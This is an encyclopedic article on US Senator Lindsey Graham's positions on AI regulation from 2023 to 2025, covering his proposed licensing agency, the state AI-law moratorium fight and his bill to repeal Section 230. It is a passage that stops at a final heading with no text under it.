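# Lindsey Graham's positions on AI regulation, 2024–2025

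## The licensing agency Graham proposed in 2023 and asked for again in January 2024

Lindsey Graham (1955–2026) was a Republican senator for South Carolina. In May 2023 he called for a federal agency that would license the makers of artificial intelligence (AI) and could revoke their licences. Over the next two and a half years he also supported replacing state AI rules with national ones and letting people sue when an AI product harmed them.

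Three terms recur throughout. Licensing means that a company may operate only with a government permit, which the government can withdraw. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law, and it bears on Graham's December 2025 call for national AI standards. Section 230 is the 1996 provision that shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Graham's Sunset Section 230 Act, also of December 2025, would have repealed it.

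Graham trained as a lawyer, entered the House of Representatives in 1995 and moved to the Senate in 2003. He chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee during much of Donald Trump's first term. In 2023 and 2024, when Democrats held the majority, he was the committee's ranking member, its senior Republican. From January 2025 he chaired the Budget Committee instead, where he steered Trump's tax package to passage. He died late on 11 July 2026, aged 71, a month after winning the primary for a fifth term, as McDaniel reported in *Sen. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, Trump ally and foreign policy hawk* (2026).

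### The hearing of 16 May 2023

The call for a licence came at a hearing of the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The three witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer at IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI. Graham was not on the subcommittee and attended as a guest. He declined to make an opening statement and took one seven-minute turn at questions. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), includes the full exchange.

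Graham began with lawsuits against social media companies. He described a mother who complains three times to a company that other users are bullying her child through its app. The company's terms of use promise to prevent bullying, but nobody replies, the child commits suicide, and Section 230 stops the family from suing. The witnesses agreed with Graham that "we don't want to do that again." Marcus added that reproducing content is different from generating it. This distinction is central to the legal question because Section 230 protects a service from liability for what somebody else wrote, and the text a chatbot produces has no such outside author. Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming the protection. Asked whether a person harmed by ChatGPT could sue the company under existing law, Altman said the question was beyond his legal expertise.

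Graham listed three "time-tested ways" to protect consumers from a product: statutes, courts and agencies. He said there were no such statutes for AI, and the courts might or might not be open. That left agencies, and he took nuclear power as his model. Nobody can build a nuclear plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also governs the construction. Altman agreed that AI tools should also need a licence. When Graham proposed an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress, which should be easy to create", Altman agreed and Marcus answered "Absolutely".

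Montgomery did not think a new agency was necessary. IBM wanted existing regulators to enforce rules for particular uses of AI. When pressed on licences, she conceded that some tools might need one. Graham said he could not understand how anyone could do without an agency for "the most transformative technology maybe ever". He proposed to the committee that it "empower an agency that issues them a license and can take it away". He suggested that companies would have a reason to behave if they could lose their business.

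Graham left it unclear whether the licence would cover each AI system or the company that makes it. His comparison with power plants and his question to Montgomery about "a license to produce one of these tools" suggest a permit for each system before anyone builds it. The threat of putting a company out of business fits better with a permit held by the company. Altman's opening statement was more specific, suggesting licensing and testing for AI models "above a threshold of capabilities". Graham neither adopted that threshold nor offered another. The transcript is therefore good evidence that he wanted an agency with the power to shut a company down, but it gives little indication of how he would have designed one.

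### The Warren–Graham bill

Ten weeks later, Graham cosponsored a design for such an agency, the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced on 27 July 2023. The official print, the U.S. Senate's *To amend the Clayton Act to establish a new Federal commission* (2023), places the bill in competition law, since the Clayton Act is a 1914 antitrust statute. The long title lists competition, transparency, privacy and national security as the bill's purposes, but not AI.

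The bill centres on a new commission. In *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023), Elizabeth Warren's Senate office described it as an independent, bipartisan regulator for the biggest platforms, "like Facebook, Google, and Amazon". The commission would write rules under the new law and enforce them alongside the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices.

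The licensing provisions are in Title VI, which sets up an Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms. Anna Lenhart, a policy fellow at George Washington University and a former technology adviser in the House, reviewed the 158-page text a week after its introduction. *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things* (Lenhart, 2023) describes the bill as the first outline in legislation of the licensing agency that Altman and Marcus had discussed in May.

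Whether a company needs a licence depends on two tests. Its service must first be a "platform", a word that takes in websites, apps, operating systems, advertising exchanges, digital assistants and other digital services. To qualify, the service has to do at least one of the following:

- let users post content that others can see, or interact with other content;
- help people or businesses to buy, sell, pay for or ship things;
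- enable "user searches or queries that access or display a large volume of information".

The second test is size, measured by monthly active users and net annual sales. A platform that meets both tests is a dominant platform and must get a licence. Every year after that, its chief executive, chief financial officer and chief information officer must jointly certify to the Office that the company is complying with the rest of the law.

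Revoking a licence is harder than Graham's remarks in May might suggest. The Office may do so only if the company has "engaged in repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct", the misconduct has harmed users, employees, communities or others, and the company has not taken steps to correct it. One dangerous product would not be enough, nor would a series of violations that the company had since corrected.

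The bill covers AI mostly by implication. Lenhart thought that the clause on searches and queries would probably cover generative AI tools, and worked out what some of the duties might then mean. A dominant platform must give users notice of its content-moderation decisions and a way to appeal, so it might have to tell them when its chatbot blocks a prompt. It may not favour its own products, so the commission could stop Google from making applications built on its language model run faster on its Android operating system. It may not operate on both sides of a market, so Google, Amazon and Microsoft might have to spin off their cloud-computing businesses. Lenhart also noted a gap in the bill, which would not make companies publish details of their training data or open their systems to outside researchers, although the commission's own staff would have sweeping access.

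The commission would also have had a general brief to respond to emerging risks, including AI, according to The Hill's *Warren, Graham partner in proposing new agency to regulate tech giants*. But AI played little part in how Graham presented the bill. His statement in the joint press release is about bullied children, human trafficking and the exploitation of minors while "the social media platforms look the other way". His Senate office's one-page summary on his website, *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023*, does not mention AI.

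The Warren–Graham bill would license large companies rather than AI models. Google would need a licence even if it had never built an AI model. Suppose a firm of ten people trains a chatbot that can give expert help with breaking into computer networks, and offers it for a monthly fee to 50,000 subscribers. The chatbot answers queries from a large store of information, so the service is probably a platform, but it is far too small to be a dominant one. However dangerous the chatbot is, the firm needs no licence, its officers certify nothing, and the Office has nothing to revoke. Under a licence of the kind Altman described, with a threshold set by capability, the firm might well have needed permission before release.

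Title IV of the bill, on privacy, would still apply to the ten-person firm because it has no size requirement. It forbids companies from designing their services in a way that causes or is likely to cause physical, economic or psychological injury, among other harms. It also requires them to reduce heightened risks of harm from what they offer. Both duties would work mainly through enforcement against products already on the market. If the developer were a non-profit, as is common among groups that release their models openly, Lenhart found it unclear whether even these duties would apply.

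Lenhart set out the arguments on both sides of this choice. Many supporters of licensing prefer to sort by risk, so that a tool for hiring or facial recognition needs approval regardless of who makes it. The usual objection is that newcomers, unlike big companies, cannot afford the cost of approval. Licensing by size avoids this problem but leaves small developers of risky systems unlicensed. That trade-off is sensible for a bill about the market power of a few platforms, but it doesn't fit the nuclear comparison well, since a small reactor needs a licence as much as a large one does.

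### Objections to a new agency

Critics objected immediately, mostly about bureaucracy. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, listed seven federal bodies that already regulated its industry, from the FTC to the Department of Transportation. CCIA (2023) argued that the new commission would duplicate the FTC's work on competition and privacy, and that it was unclear whether the commission's power over AI would extend to every sector of the economy or only to "a handful of companies". On Lenhart's reading, only a few companies would need a licence, but the privacy duties would apply to everyone.

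Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the FTC, objected to the cost of a new agency and to the overlapping jurisdictions. The Washington Times (2023) quoted him as saying, "Thankfully the Warren/Graham bill isn't going anywhere." The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in a letter to *The New York Times*, *A Bipartisan Plan to Limit Big Tech*, that a licensing authority would stall the growth of AI in America and hand the advantage to China. That objection has some force for Google or Microsoft, but much less for start-ups, which would have needed no licence.

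Graham and Warren had made their case in the same newspaper on the day the bill was introduced. They openly called for a regulator "charged with licensing and policing" the largest technology companies, a phrase that Wolfe (2023) cited as a reason for alarm in *Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham Will Break the Internet*. The senators argued that laws aimed at one abuse at a time had failed. In the passage that The Hill quoted, they blamed Congress, which "is too slow" and "lacks the tech expertise", and lobbyists, who could defeat such laws one by one. They had some recent evidence, since two bipartisan antitrust bills had cleared the Judiciary Committee in 2022 but never reached a vote of the full Senate. As precedent, they cited Congress's creation of the Interstate Commerce Commission for the railroads in 1887, the FTC in 1914 and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1934, in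 a passage that the blog kipcurrierethics (2023) excerpted under the title *When It Comes to Big Tech, Enough Is Enough*.

This is a decent argument for giving the job to an agency instead of passing one statute after another. It is a weaker answer to Chilson and CCIA, who asked why the job should go to a *new* agency when the FTC already existed. The bill would also have let the FTC and the Department of Justice enforce the same law, so some overlap was intended. Supporters presented the overlap as a strength. Nicole Gill of Accountable Tech, which endorsed the bill, said the commission would "complement the work of our existing regulatory bodies".

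### The letter of January 2024 and the end of the bill

Six months later Graham asked for the agency again, this time in a letter about AI. Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic leader of the Senate, had started a series of meetings on AI policy, the AI Insight Forums, in September 2023. On 23 January 2024 Graham, Warren and two other Democrats, Michael Bennet of Colorado and Peter Welch of Vermont, wrote to Schumer that the moment "requires a new federal agency" (Bennet, Welch and colleagues, 2024).

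They supported this with three agencies that Congress had set up for new and risky industries: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which they dated to 1906 and to revelations about unsafe factories; the FCC in 1934, for radio, television and the telephone; and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958, at the start of the jet age. They answered the complaint about overlap by arguing that "parceling out oversight to various agencies" would leave a fragmented system that rich companies could exploit. They wanted a "dedicated and nimble agency", a phrase close to Graham's wording at the hearing.

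In the letter, the senators agreed that Congress must regulate AI, and they feared that AI tools would worsen existing harms to children and to competition. But they wrote that "it would be a mistake to fixate on AI" and ignore the wider threats from the industry. They argued that the companies that had done the damage through social media also stood to gain from AI, so the remedy was to regulate the companies.

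The letter does not mention licences for AI models or use the word "license". This is a little odd given its examples, the FDA and the FAA. The FDA approves new drugs before anyone may sell them, and the FAA certifies aircraft designs before they carry passengers. Either would have served as a precedent for approving an AI model before its release. The senators used them only to show that Congress creates specialist agencies when a complicated industry appears.

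One possible explanation is that the letter had to cover two bills. According to Elizabeth Warren's Senate office, in *Warren, Bennet, Graham, Welch, Urge Leader Schumer to Support New Agency* (2024), it recommended both the Warren–Graham bill and the Digital Platform Commission Act, which Bennet and Welch had first introduced in 2022. The 2023 version of the latter bill dealt with AI more explicitly. Its commission would have regulated platforms "including AI processes", and a Code Council would have drafted voluntary and enforceable policies for them, according to *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. With two different designs, the four senators could most easily agree that an agency should exist. The letter shows that Graham still wanted one eight months after the hearing and still supported a bill that included a licence, but not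 that he still wanted AI tools to need a licence of their own.

Chilson's forecast proved right. Congress Docket's bill-tracking page, *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023), lists two actions, introduction and referral to the Judiciary Committee, both on 27 July 2023. Graham was the senior Republican on that committee, but the Democratic chairman, Richard Durbin, controlled its agenda, and the bill never advanced. It lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

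Graham does not appear to have reintroduced the bill in the next Congress, when his party held the majority. This is limited evidence that he changed his mind, because Warren had been the lead sponsor and the decision to try again was at least as much hers. Graham also now chaired the Budget Committee, which had no say over such a bill.

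## State AI laws and national standards in 2025

As chairman of the Budget Committee, Graham managed H.R. 1, the Republican tax and spending package also known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The bill became the focus of the main fight over AI law in 2025 because, from May until 1 July, it contained a proposed ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws.

### From a ban to a condition on federal money

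The House version was a simple ban on state AI regulation. It took up 450 words of the bill, which the House passed on a party-line vote on 22 May (Poynter, 2025). Supporters said that a patchwork of state laws would stifle innovation and hinder American competition with China. The ban applied to state rules on AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems", a category wide enough to include the software some landlords use to set rents.

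In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued against the moratorium and listed some of the state laws it put at risk. Colorado was about to require developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. Utah required certain businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with generative AI. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protected people's voices from imitation. States could still have passed such laws, but Cantwell thought they were unlikely to do so if they could not enforce them. On Cantwell's reading, criminal penalties for sexually explicit deepfakes would have survived, but victims would have lost their right to sue under state law. The loss of that right bears directly on Graham's position, because he had complained at the 2023 hearing that a bereaved family could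 not sue.

The Senate could not simply copy the House text. Republicans held 53 seats, short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster, so they were using budget reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority, as PYMNTS's *Moratorium On State AI Regulations Clears Key Procedural Hurdle in Senate* (2025) explained. Under the Byrd Rule, any senator may object to a provision in a reconciliation bill that is not really about the budget. If the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on procedure, finds a violation, only 60 votes can save the provision, CFO Dive noted. A ban on enforcing state laws had no obvious place in a budget. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, predicted, "It's going to get bounced", according to Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025).

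Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, got round the problem by making the ban a condition of federal funding, so that it looked like a rule about spending. Under the text of 5 June, states would have had to observe the ten-year moratorium to receive grants from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays for internet connections. Elizabeth MacDonough, the parliamentarian, cleared the provision on 21 June. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) called her decision a surprise. The version she approved also had a milder name for the moratorium, "temporary pause", Axios (2025) reported.

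Cruz said the condition applied only to states that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund. After he released another revision on 25 June, Cantwell responded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation* (2025) that the revision still held the programme's $42 billion "hostage".

The drafting gave both Cruz and Cantwell some support, judging by a later version printed in full in the Congressional Record. A state that took none of the new money would not have risked any funding. If a state took some and then enforced a forbidden law, the federal government could take back "grant funds awarded" to it, a phrase not limited to the new fund. A state that accepted a few million dollars might therefore have put a much larger broadband grant at risk. Cantwell's $42 billion was the most that could be at risk, if every state took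 the new money.

### The five-year compromise

Republicans were divided over the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed it, according to a press release from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect the ELVIS Act and state laws on child safety. On 30 June Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise, which became amendment 2602.

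The compromise would have halved the pause to five years. It would also have let states keep enforcing general laws that also applied to AI, such as those on unfair business practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's voice or likeness. But these laws were exempt only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". EPIC (2025), a privacy group, argued that this test might still prevent states from enforcing the laws Blackburn cared about. For example, a company that sells imitations of singers' voices could say that the ELVIS Act, a law against imitating voices, burdens it more than anyone else because imitation is its whole business.

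The deal lasted less than a day. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Blackburn backed out and joined the Democrats. Cruz withdrew the agreement after telling the Senate that Trump had thought it terrific, that it would have passed easily, and that "outside interests" had opposed it. He suggested that the Senate remove the whole provision by voice vote, which does not record how each senator voted, because "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter". Blackburn insisted on a roll call. She said that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy or AI, and that the states had done the work instead.

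### Graham's amendment and the 99–1 vote

The moratorium was in the Senate's version of H.R. 1, which was offered in Graham's name as amendment 2360, a substitute for the bill's entire text. The Congressional Record lists it as "Thune (for Graham)", meaning that John Thune, the majority leader, offered it on Graham's behalf. The AI provision was section 40012. Removing it required amending Graham's amendment, so Blackburn and Cantwell drafted amendment 2814, whose only instruction was "Strike section 40012."

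The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, according to the log of the Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025). The official transcript is dated 30 June because the session ran through the night. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote against it. Graham voted for it, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record.

Graham formally proposed the moratorium, then voted to remove it a few hours before the bill passed. Neither act reveals much about what he thought of it. In reconciliation, several committees write their own parts of the bill and the Budget Committee combines them, so the Budget chairman's name goes on the whole package. Graham's amendment also covered taxes, Medicaid, border security and much else, and Cruz and his committee had written the AI section. Graham's sponsorship shows at most that he was willing to carry the provision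 in a bill he wanted for other reasons.

Bill Hagerty, the Tennessee Republican who was presiding, ruled that the chair would uphold objections to the bill under the budget laws only if Graham considered them valid, according to The Hill's *Graham claims sole authority to decide if GOP megabill complies with budget*. Graham used this authority to settle how the Senate would count the cost of extending the 2017 tax cuts, and told his colleagues he was "a very happy Budget chair". But MacDonough made the ruling that kept the moratorium in the bill, and there is no sign that Graham was involved in it.

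The vote to strike the provision is weak evidence of Graham's position because the compromise had already failed and the outcome was certain. Even Cruz, who had written the provision and defended it minutes earlier, voted to remove it. A vote on the compromise would have been far more informative, since Graham would have had to choose between Trump's preference and the objections of Republican governors. Cruz withdrew the compromise before the Senate could vote on it.

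Some senators who voted to strike the moratorium still wanted a national AI standard. Josh Hawley of Missouri, one of the moratorium's strongest Republican critics, told Fox News later in the year that he agreed Congress should "create one standard". In 2026, Blackburn also argued for a single federal rulebook, in The Daily Signal's *Why America Needs One Rulebook for AI*. They objected to suspending state laws before Congress had replaced them. Graham may have agreed with them or with Cruz, or he may have given the matter little thought.

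Graham made no known public remark about the moratorium between May and July 2025, although he may have said something to a trade publication. Several colleagues spoke out, including Hawley and Schatz, who both attacked the provision when Privacy Daily asked them about it in June. In his closing speech on the bill, Graham promised "five very brief points" in its favour. He ran out of time on the first, border security, and said that the bill fixed that "and a bunch of other stuff". The AI section had already been removed, so he had little reason to mention it.

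Graham was also under less pressure at home than Blackburn was. South Carolina is not among Cantwell's examples, and Government Technology's *Lawmaker Pushes Back on Federal AI Rule Moratorium* observed that the state had done less to regulate AI than Colorado or Tennessee. It did pass laws in 2025 against AI-generated "revenge porn" and child sexual abuse material, but it was unclear whether a moratorium would have applied to them.

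### The interview of 8 December 2025

The moratorium's supporters tried again in the autumn, hoping to attach preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence bill nearly every year, so it attracts proposals that would struggle to pass alone. More than 270 state lawmakers from both parties signed a letter against the idea. Five were from South Carolina, including Brandon Guffey, a Republican who was a leader of the campaign. Guffey told *The State*, in an article republished by Government Technology, that a moratorium could be "one of the most detrimental things of my entire generation" and that he had spoken to members of Congress in Washington. The article does not name Graham among them. The attempt had failed by early December, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

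On Monday 8 December, Graham discussed AI with Paul Gigot, the editorial page editor of *The Wall Street Journal*, before an audience at one of the newspaper's events. The newspaper published a clip of three minutes and 26 seconds under the title *Lindsey Graham*, with a caption that summarises his view as a call for national standards and guardrails "without stifling innovation". Raw Story's *'You'll drive everybody crazy!' Trump ally undercuts him on key regulation issue* has the fullest quotations. Raw Story is a left-leaning news site with an evident interest in a quarrel between Graham and Trump, but its quotations agree with the caption on the main points.

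Graham told Gigot that there would have to be "national standards, or else you'll drive everybody crazy". He wanted "some guardrails on how to develop the technology" but warned that with "too much government, you're going to be left behind". He called the task "a bipartisan exercise" and thought Congress faced a big decision in 2026. He also said that Trump wanted "to do a summit on AI", although Trump had announced no details. In his one concrete example, Graham said the owner of a driverless car is "on the hook" if it runs somebody over.

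By "national standards", Graham probably meant rules that would preempt at least some state AI laws. Congress sometimes sets a national minimum and lets states go further, as Corporate Compliance Insights pointed out. But a minimum would not have solved the problem Graham described, because California and Colorado could still add different requirements and leave companies with conflicting rules. He left open how much state law should be preempted, and whether that should happen before the federal rules were ready.

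In 2023 Graham wanted an agency to make the rules because he thought Congress was too slow and knew too little about technology. In the interview he spoke of "a big decision we're going to make", which puts Congress in charge. An agency would still be possible, since Congress would have to create it, but he did not ask for one in the published quotations.

His examples also suggest a different view of when the government should step in. At the 2023 hearing he compared AI to a nuclear power plant, which nobody may build without permission. In his driverless car example, the law applies after somebody has been run over. His remark about guardrails on how companies "develop" AI does suggest some earlier control, which could in theory include a licence. But a warning against "too much government" is an odd way to introduce licensing. The warning is closer to the R Street Institute's earlier objection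 to his own bill, that licensing would slow America down and benefit China, although Graham did not say who would leave the country behind.

The penalty had also changed. In 2023 a company could lose its licence and with it the right to do business, whereas being "on the hook" presumably means paying damages. Graham also put the responsibility on the car's owner, which may or may not have been deliberate. If the owner is a taxi company, a business pays, but if the owner is a private buyer, the buyer pays and the manufacturer that wrote the driving software may escape liability unless the law gives the victim or the buyer a claim against it. In 2023 he had focused on suing the technology companies themselves. A one-sentence example in a live interview is weak evidence of his position, and he may simply have been describing how he thought the law already worked.

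### Trump's executive order

Raw Story presented the interview as a break with Trump. Its article says Trump "has sought to prevent" national standards and incorrectly reports that he signed an order against state AI regulation the same Monday. On that day, 8 December, Trump only announced on social media that he would soon sign an order, according to an article in *The Atlantic* by former defence secretary Chuck Hagel, excerpted in Currier (2025). He signed it on 11 December, with Cruz beside him in the Oval Office, according to the photograph caption in Levy (2026). Graham spoke before the order was final, so he cannot have been replying to it.

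The order also could not prohibit states from passing AI laws, although Raw Story and many larger outlets reported that it did. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) criticised the press for repeating that claim. Preemption requires a federal law, whereas an executive order instructs the government's own departments. Trump could still put pressure on the states through Department of Justice lawsuits and the loss of federal funding, according to News From The States. The loss of funding resembles Cruz's broadband condition, although Congress had refused to enact that condition. Some areas of regulation were exempt, including child safety, according to Briefly's *Bipartisan pair of senators acknowledge need for federal AI standard*.

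The order also asked Congress for a national standard to replace state AI laws, which is very nearly what Graham had requested three days earlier. This is hard to reconcile with Raw Story's account that he was undercutting Trump. His complaint about conflicting rules was also the standard argument for the moratorium. MeriTalk reported that Cruz made it at a Politico event, where he called for "one clear federal standard" and said that contradictory rules from every state and city would ensure failure. Raw Story's reasoning would also apply to Cruz, who attended the signing.

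Raw Story has a point about guardrails. Trump had been reluctant to restrict AI companies, and the moratorium would have suspended state rules without adding any federal ones. Graham wanted some rules. How far this separated him from Trump depends on what those rules would have contained, and he was vague about that. The AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* warns that a weak federal standard can have the same effect as a moratorium, since it removes state laws and puts little in their place. A strict standard would have been a real departure from Trump's policy. Graham's remarks are compatible with either, so the interview supports the view that he and Trump agreed on a single national rule but leaves open whether they agreed on how strict it should be.

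The order called for the administration to prepare a legislative recommendation, and a bill based on it would have forced Graham to be more specific. No remarks by him on federal AI rules from January to July 2026 have been found.

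## Harm to children and the right to sue

Graham was vague about what national AI standards should contain but specific about lawsuits. He complained at the 2023 AI hearing that a bereaved family could not sue, and by the end of 2025 that complaint had led to a bill to repeal Section 230. Nearly everything he said for the bill was about social media, so its importance for AI depends more on the law than on his speeches.

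### The hearing of 31 January 2024

The letter to Schumer included harm to children among its reasons for a new agency. Eight days later, the heads of Meta, TikTok, X, Snap and Discord appeared before the Judiciary Committee at a hearing on the sexual exploitation of children online. Graham told the story of the son of Brandon Guffey, the South Carolina legislator who later campaigned against the AI moratorium. A gang in Nigeria posed as a girlfriend on Instagram, obtained compromising photos and demanded money. The boy paid, the threats continued, and he killed himself. "You have blood on your hands," Graham told Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the other executives, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, Iyer and Miller, 2024).

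Graham said, "It is now time to repeal Section 230." Until then he had also backed a narrower remedy, the EARN IT Act, which he wrote with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Under that bill, a company could lose its immunity if children were exploited on its service and it had not followed good practice. The committee had unanimously approved this and four other child-safety bills, and Graham complained that such bills "leave the committee and they die". He asked Jason Citron of Discord about each bill, and Citron did not say yes to any.

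Graham still supported the idea of an agency. He repeated his list from May 2023 almost unchanged: lawsuits, statutes, or "a commission of sorts" that could "take your license away", and he mentioned his work with Warren. But he now put the courts first, telling the committee that nothing would change "until the courtroom door is open to victims of social media". Peter Welch, rather than Graham, asked the executives about the agency the two senators had just recommended to Schumer. Zuckerberg replied that it "could be a reasonable solution", with pros and cons.

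AI came up only in passing at the hearing. Graham mentioned it once, after warning that foreign governments would use the platforms to attack American democracy in 2024: "We're exposed and AI is just starting." The remark concerned elections, and he did not connect it with children or lawsuits. Linda Yaccarino of X said AI would make offenders' tactics more sophisticated, while Zuckerberg and Citron mentioned it as a tool for finding abusive material. Although the hearing is strong evidence of Graham's views on suing social media companies, it offers almost none about suing AI companies.

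### The Sunset Section 230 Act

Graham introduced his repeal bill, S. 3546, on 17 December 2025, nine days after the *Wall Street Journal* interview. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) is a short bill that repeals Section 230 in one sentence and does not replace it. Most of the remaining text updates other statutes that use Section 230's definitions.

The bill had ten sponsors, five from each party. The Republicans were Graham, Chuck Grassley, Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ashley Moody; the Democrats were Richard Durbin, Sheldon Whitehouse, Amy Klobuchar, Blumenthal and Welch. All ten sat on the Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chaired, but the Senate sent the bill to Cruz's Commerce Committee.

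The repeal would take effect two years after the bill became law. In the Office of Senator Lindsey Graham's *Graham Leads Bill to Sunset Section 230 Immunity, Protect Americans Online* (2025), Blumenthal explained the delay by saying that companies could "either negotiate sensible reforms now or lose your absolute immunity forever". Section 230 currently stays in force if Congress does nothing, so a company that dislikes a reform only has to block it. If the bill passed, companies would lose their immunity unless Congress enacted a new law within two years, and they would probably have to accept conditions to get one.

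One difficulty with the plan is that its threat begins only when the bill becomes law. Until then, inaction favours the companies, and they can try to defeat the bill. If it passes, they could use the two years to lobby for an extension. Graham said less about bargaining than Blumenthal and Durbin did. In the same press release, he said it was time to give people harmed by "these behemoths" their "day in court", which suggests that he would have been content with plain repeal.

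The release does not mention AI. Graham's statement is about "giant social media platforms", and the background section lists harassment, bullying, child sexual abuse material and sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. AI does appear in a letter that Graham led the same week, which asked Thune and Schumer for a vote in February. According to Fox News, which paraphrased the wording on deepfakes, the senators' examples of harm included the creation of AI deepfake pornography, the grooming of children, the sale of fentanyl-laced pills and recruitment by terrorists.

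In a statement to Fox News about the letter, Graham said his New Year's wish was for Congress "to bring social media companies to heel". He wanted "regulations and accountability for the largest businesses in the history of the country" as well as lawsuits. Less than two weeks earlier, he had warned that "too much government" would leave someone behind on AI. The two remarks are compatible if he saw social media as an old industry that had escaped regulation and AI as a new one that regulation might hold back. But Meta and Google operate in both industries, and he never explained how he would distinguish between the two.

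### A family's lawsuit before and after repeal

At the January 2024 hearing, Graham asked Zuckerberg whether Guffey should be allowed to sue. "I think that they can sue us," Zuckerberg said. Graham replied that Guffey could not. Anyone can file a lawsuit, but courts often dismiss such cases under Section 230 before the evidence comes out.

*Doe v. Twitter*, one of the cases that senators discussed that day, shows how this works. Whitehouse described the case in remarks that Hendrix and colleagues transcribed. A blackmailer had obtained sexual videos of a boy aged 13 or 14, and a compilation appeared on Twitter in 2019. A member of the public reported it on Christmas Day, and Twitter did nothing. The boy learned of the video from his classmates in January and became suicidal. He and his parents contacted the company on 21 and 22 January, but it took the video down only on 30 January, after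 federal law enforcement stepped in.

The family sued, and Twitter invoked Section 230. At this early stage, a judge assumes that the family's account is true and asks whether the claim would hold the company responsible as the publisher of something another person posted. If so, the claim fails, even if the company behaved badly. The district court ruled that Section 230 barred the family's claim. When a case ends this early, the company also avoids handing over its internal documents. Graham was referring to this when he said that Meta's emails about child safety "would be great for punitive damages" if the courts were open to such claims.

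After repeal, Twitter could no longer use that defence. The family would still have to show that the company owed their son a duty of care, breached it and harmed him by doing so. They would have a good argument, because Twitter left the video up for 36 days after the first report. Guffey's case might be harder because the gang committed the crime, and the family would need evidence that Instagram could have foreseen and prevented it. Repeal would therefore let both families argue their cases in court, but neither would be certain to win. The bill also doesn't specify whether it covers harm that occurred before it took effect, so Guffey might have had to argue that point first.

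Some lawsuits already succeed with Section 230 in place. In 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for endangering children, according to the Medill News Service. Graham's repeated claim that the companies "can't be sued" was too sweeping. But the award consisted of civil penalties, which punish a company for breaking the law rather than compensating a particular family. *Sunset Section 230 Introduced*, a National Center on Sexual Exploitation statement supporting the bill, lists several victims whose suits failed. In one of those cases, *L.W. v. Snap*, a convicted predator had used Snapchat to groom a 12-year-old girl.

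### Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own words

All these cases involve something a user posted. Under Section 230, a service is not the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider", meaning anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. When a chatbot writes a reply, its developer seems to be at least partly responsible for the words. On that reading, the developer is itself a provider and already lacks immunity. Altman took much the same position in 2023, when he told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming the protection.

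A company could argue that its chatbot only rearranges what others provide, because it learns from text that other people wrote and responds to a user's prompt. This argument is plausible when the chatbot quotes a web page word for word, much as a search engine does, but much less plausible when it composes a message encouraging a teenager to kill himself, which nobody else wrote.

In the best-known early case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her son became attached to one and killed himself. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. Character.AI had relied on the First Amendment, not Section 230, and Conway was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling shows that a family's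 suit against an AI company can survive a motion to dismiss while Section 230 is still law. However, Conway did not have to decide whether Section 230 immunity applies, and a district court's ruling does not bind other courts.

Repeal would therefore probably change little for a company whose chatbot causes harm with its own words, since it would remove a defence that the company might try but that looks weak. It would affect a social network where users post AI images they have made much more. If a boy uses an app to turn a classmate's photo into a nude and posts it on the network, Section 230 protects the network because the boy supplied the image. The app's developer is in a different position because its software helped make the image. Deepfake pornography was thus a sensible example for a letter about Section 230, but in that example AI is a source of harmful posts and the social network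 is the main target.

Some of the bill's supporters expected it to cover AI companies too. Kristin Bride, who linked her 16-year-old son's suicide to "dangerously designed anonymous apps", thanked the sponsors for a bill to hold "social media and AI companies accountable" in a press release from Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the role of money in politics. Graham did not make that claim in the press release or in his statement to Fox News.

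### Three bills that dealt with AI directly

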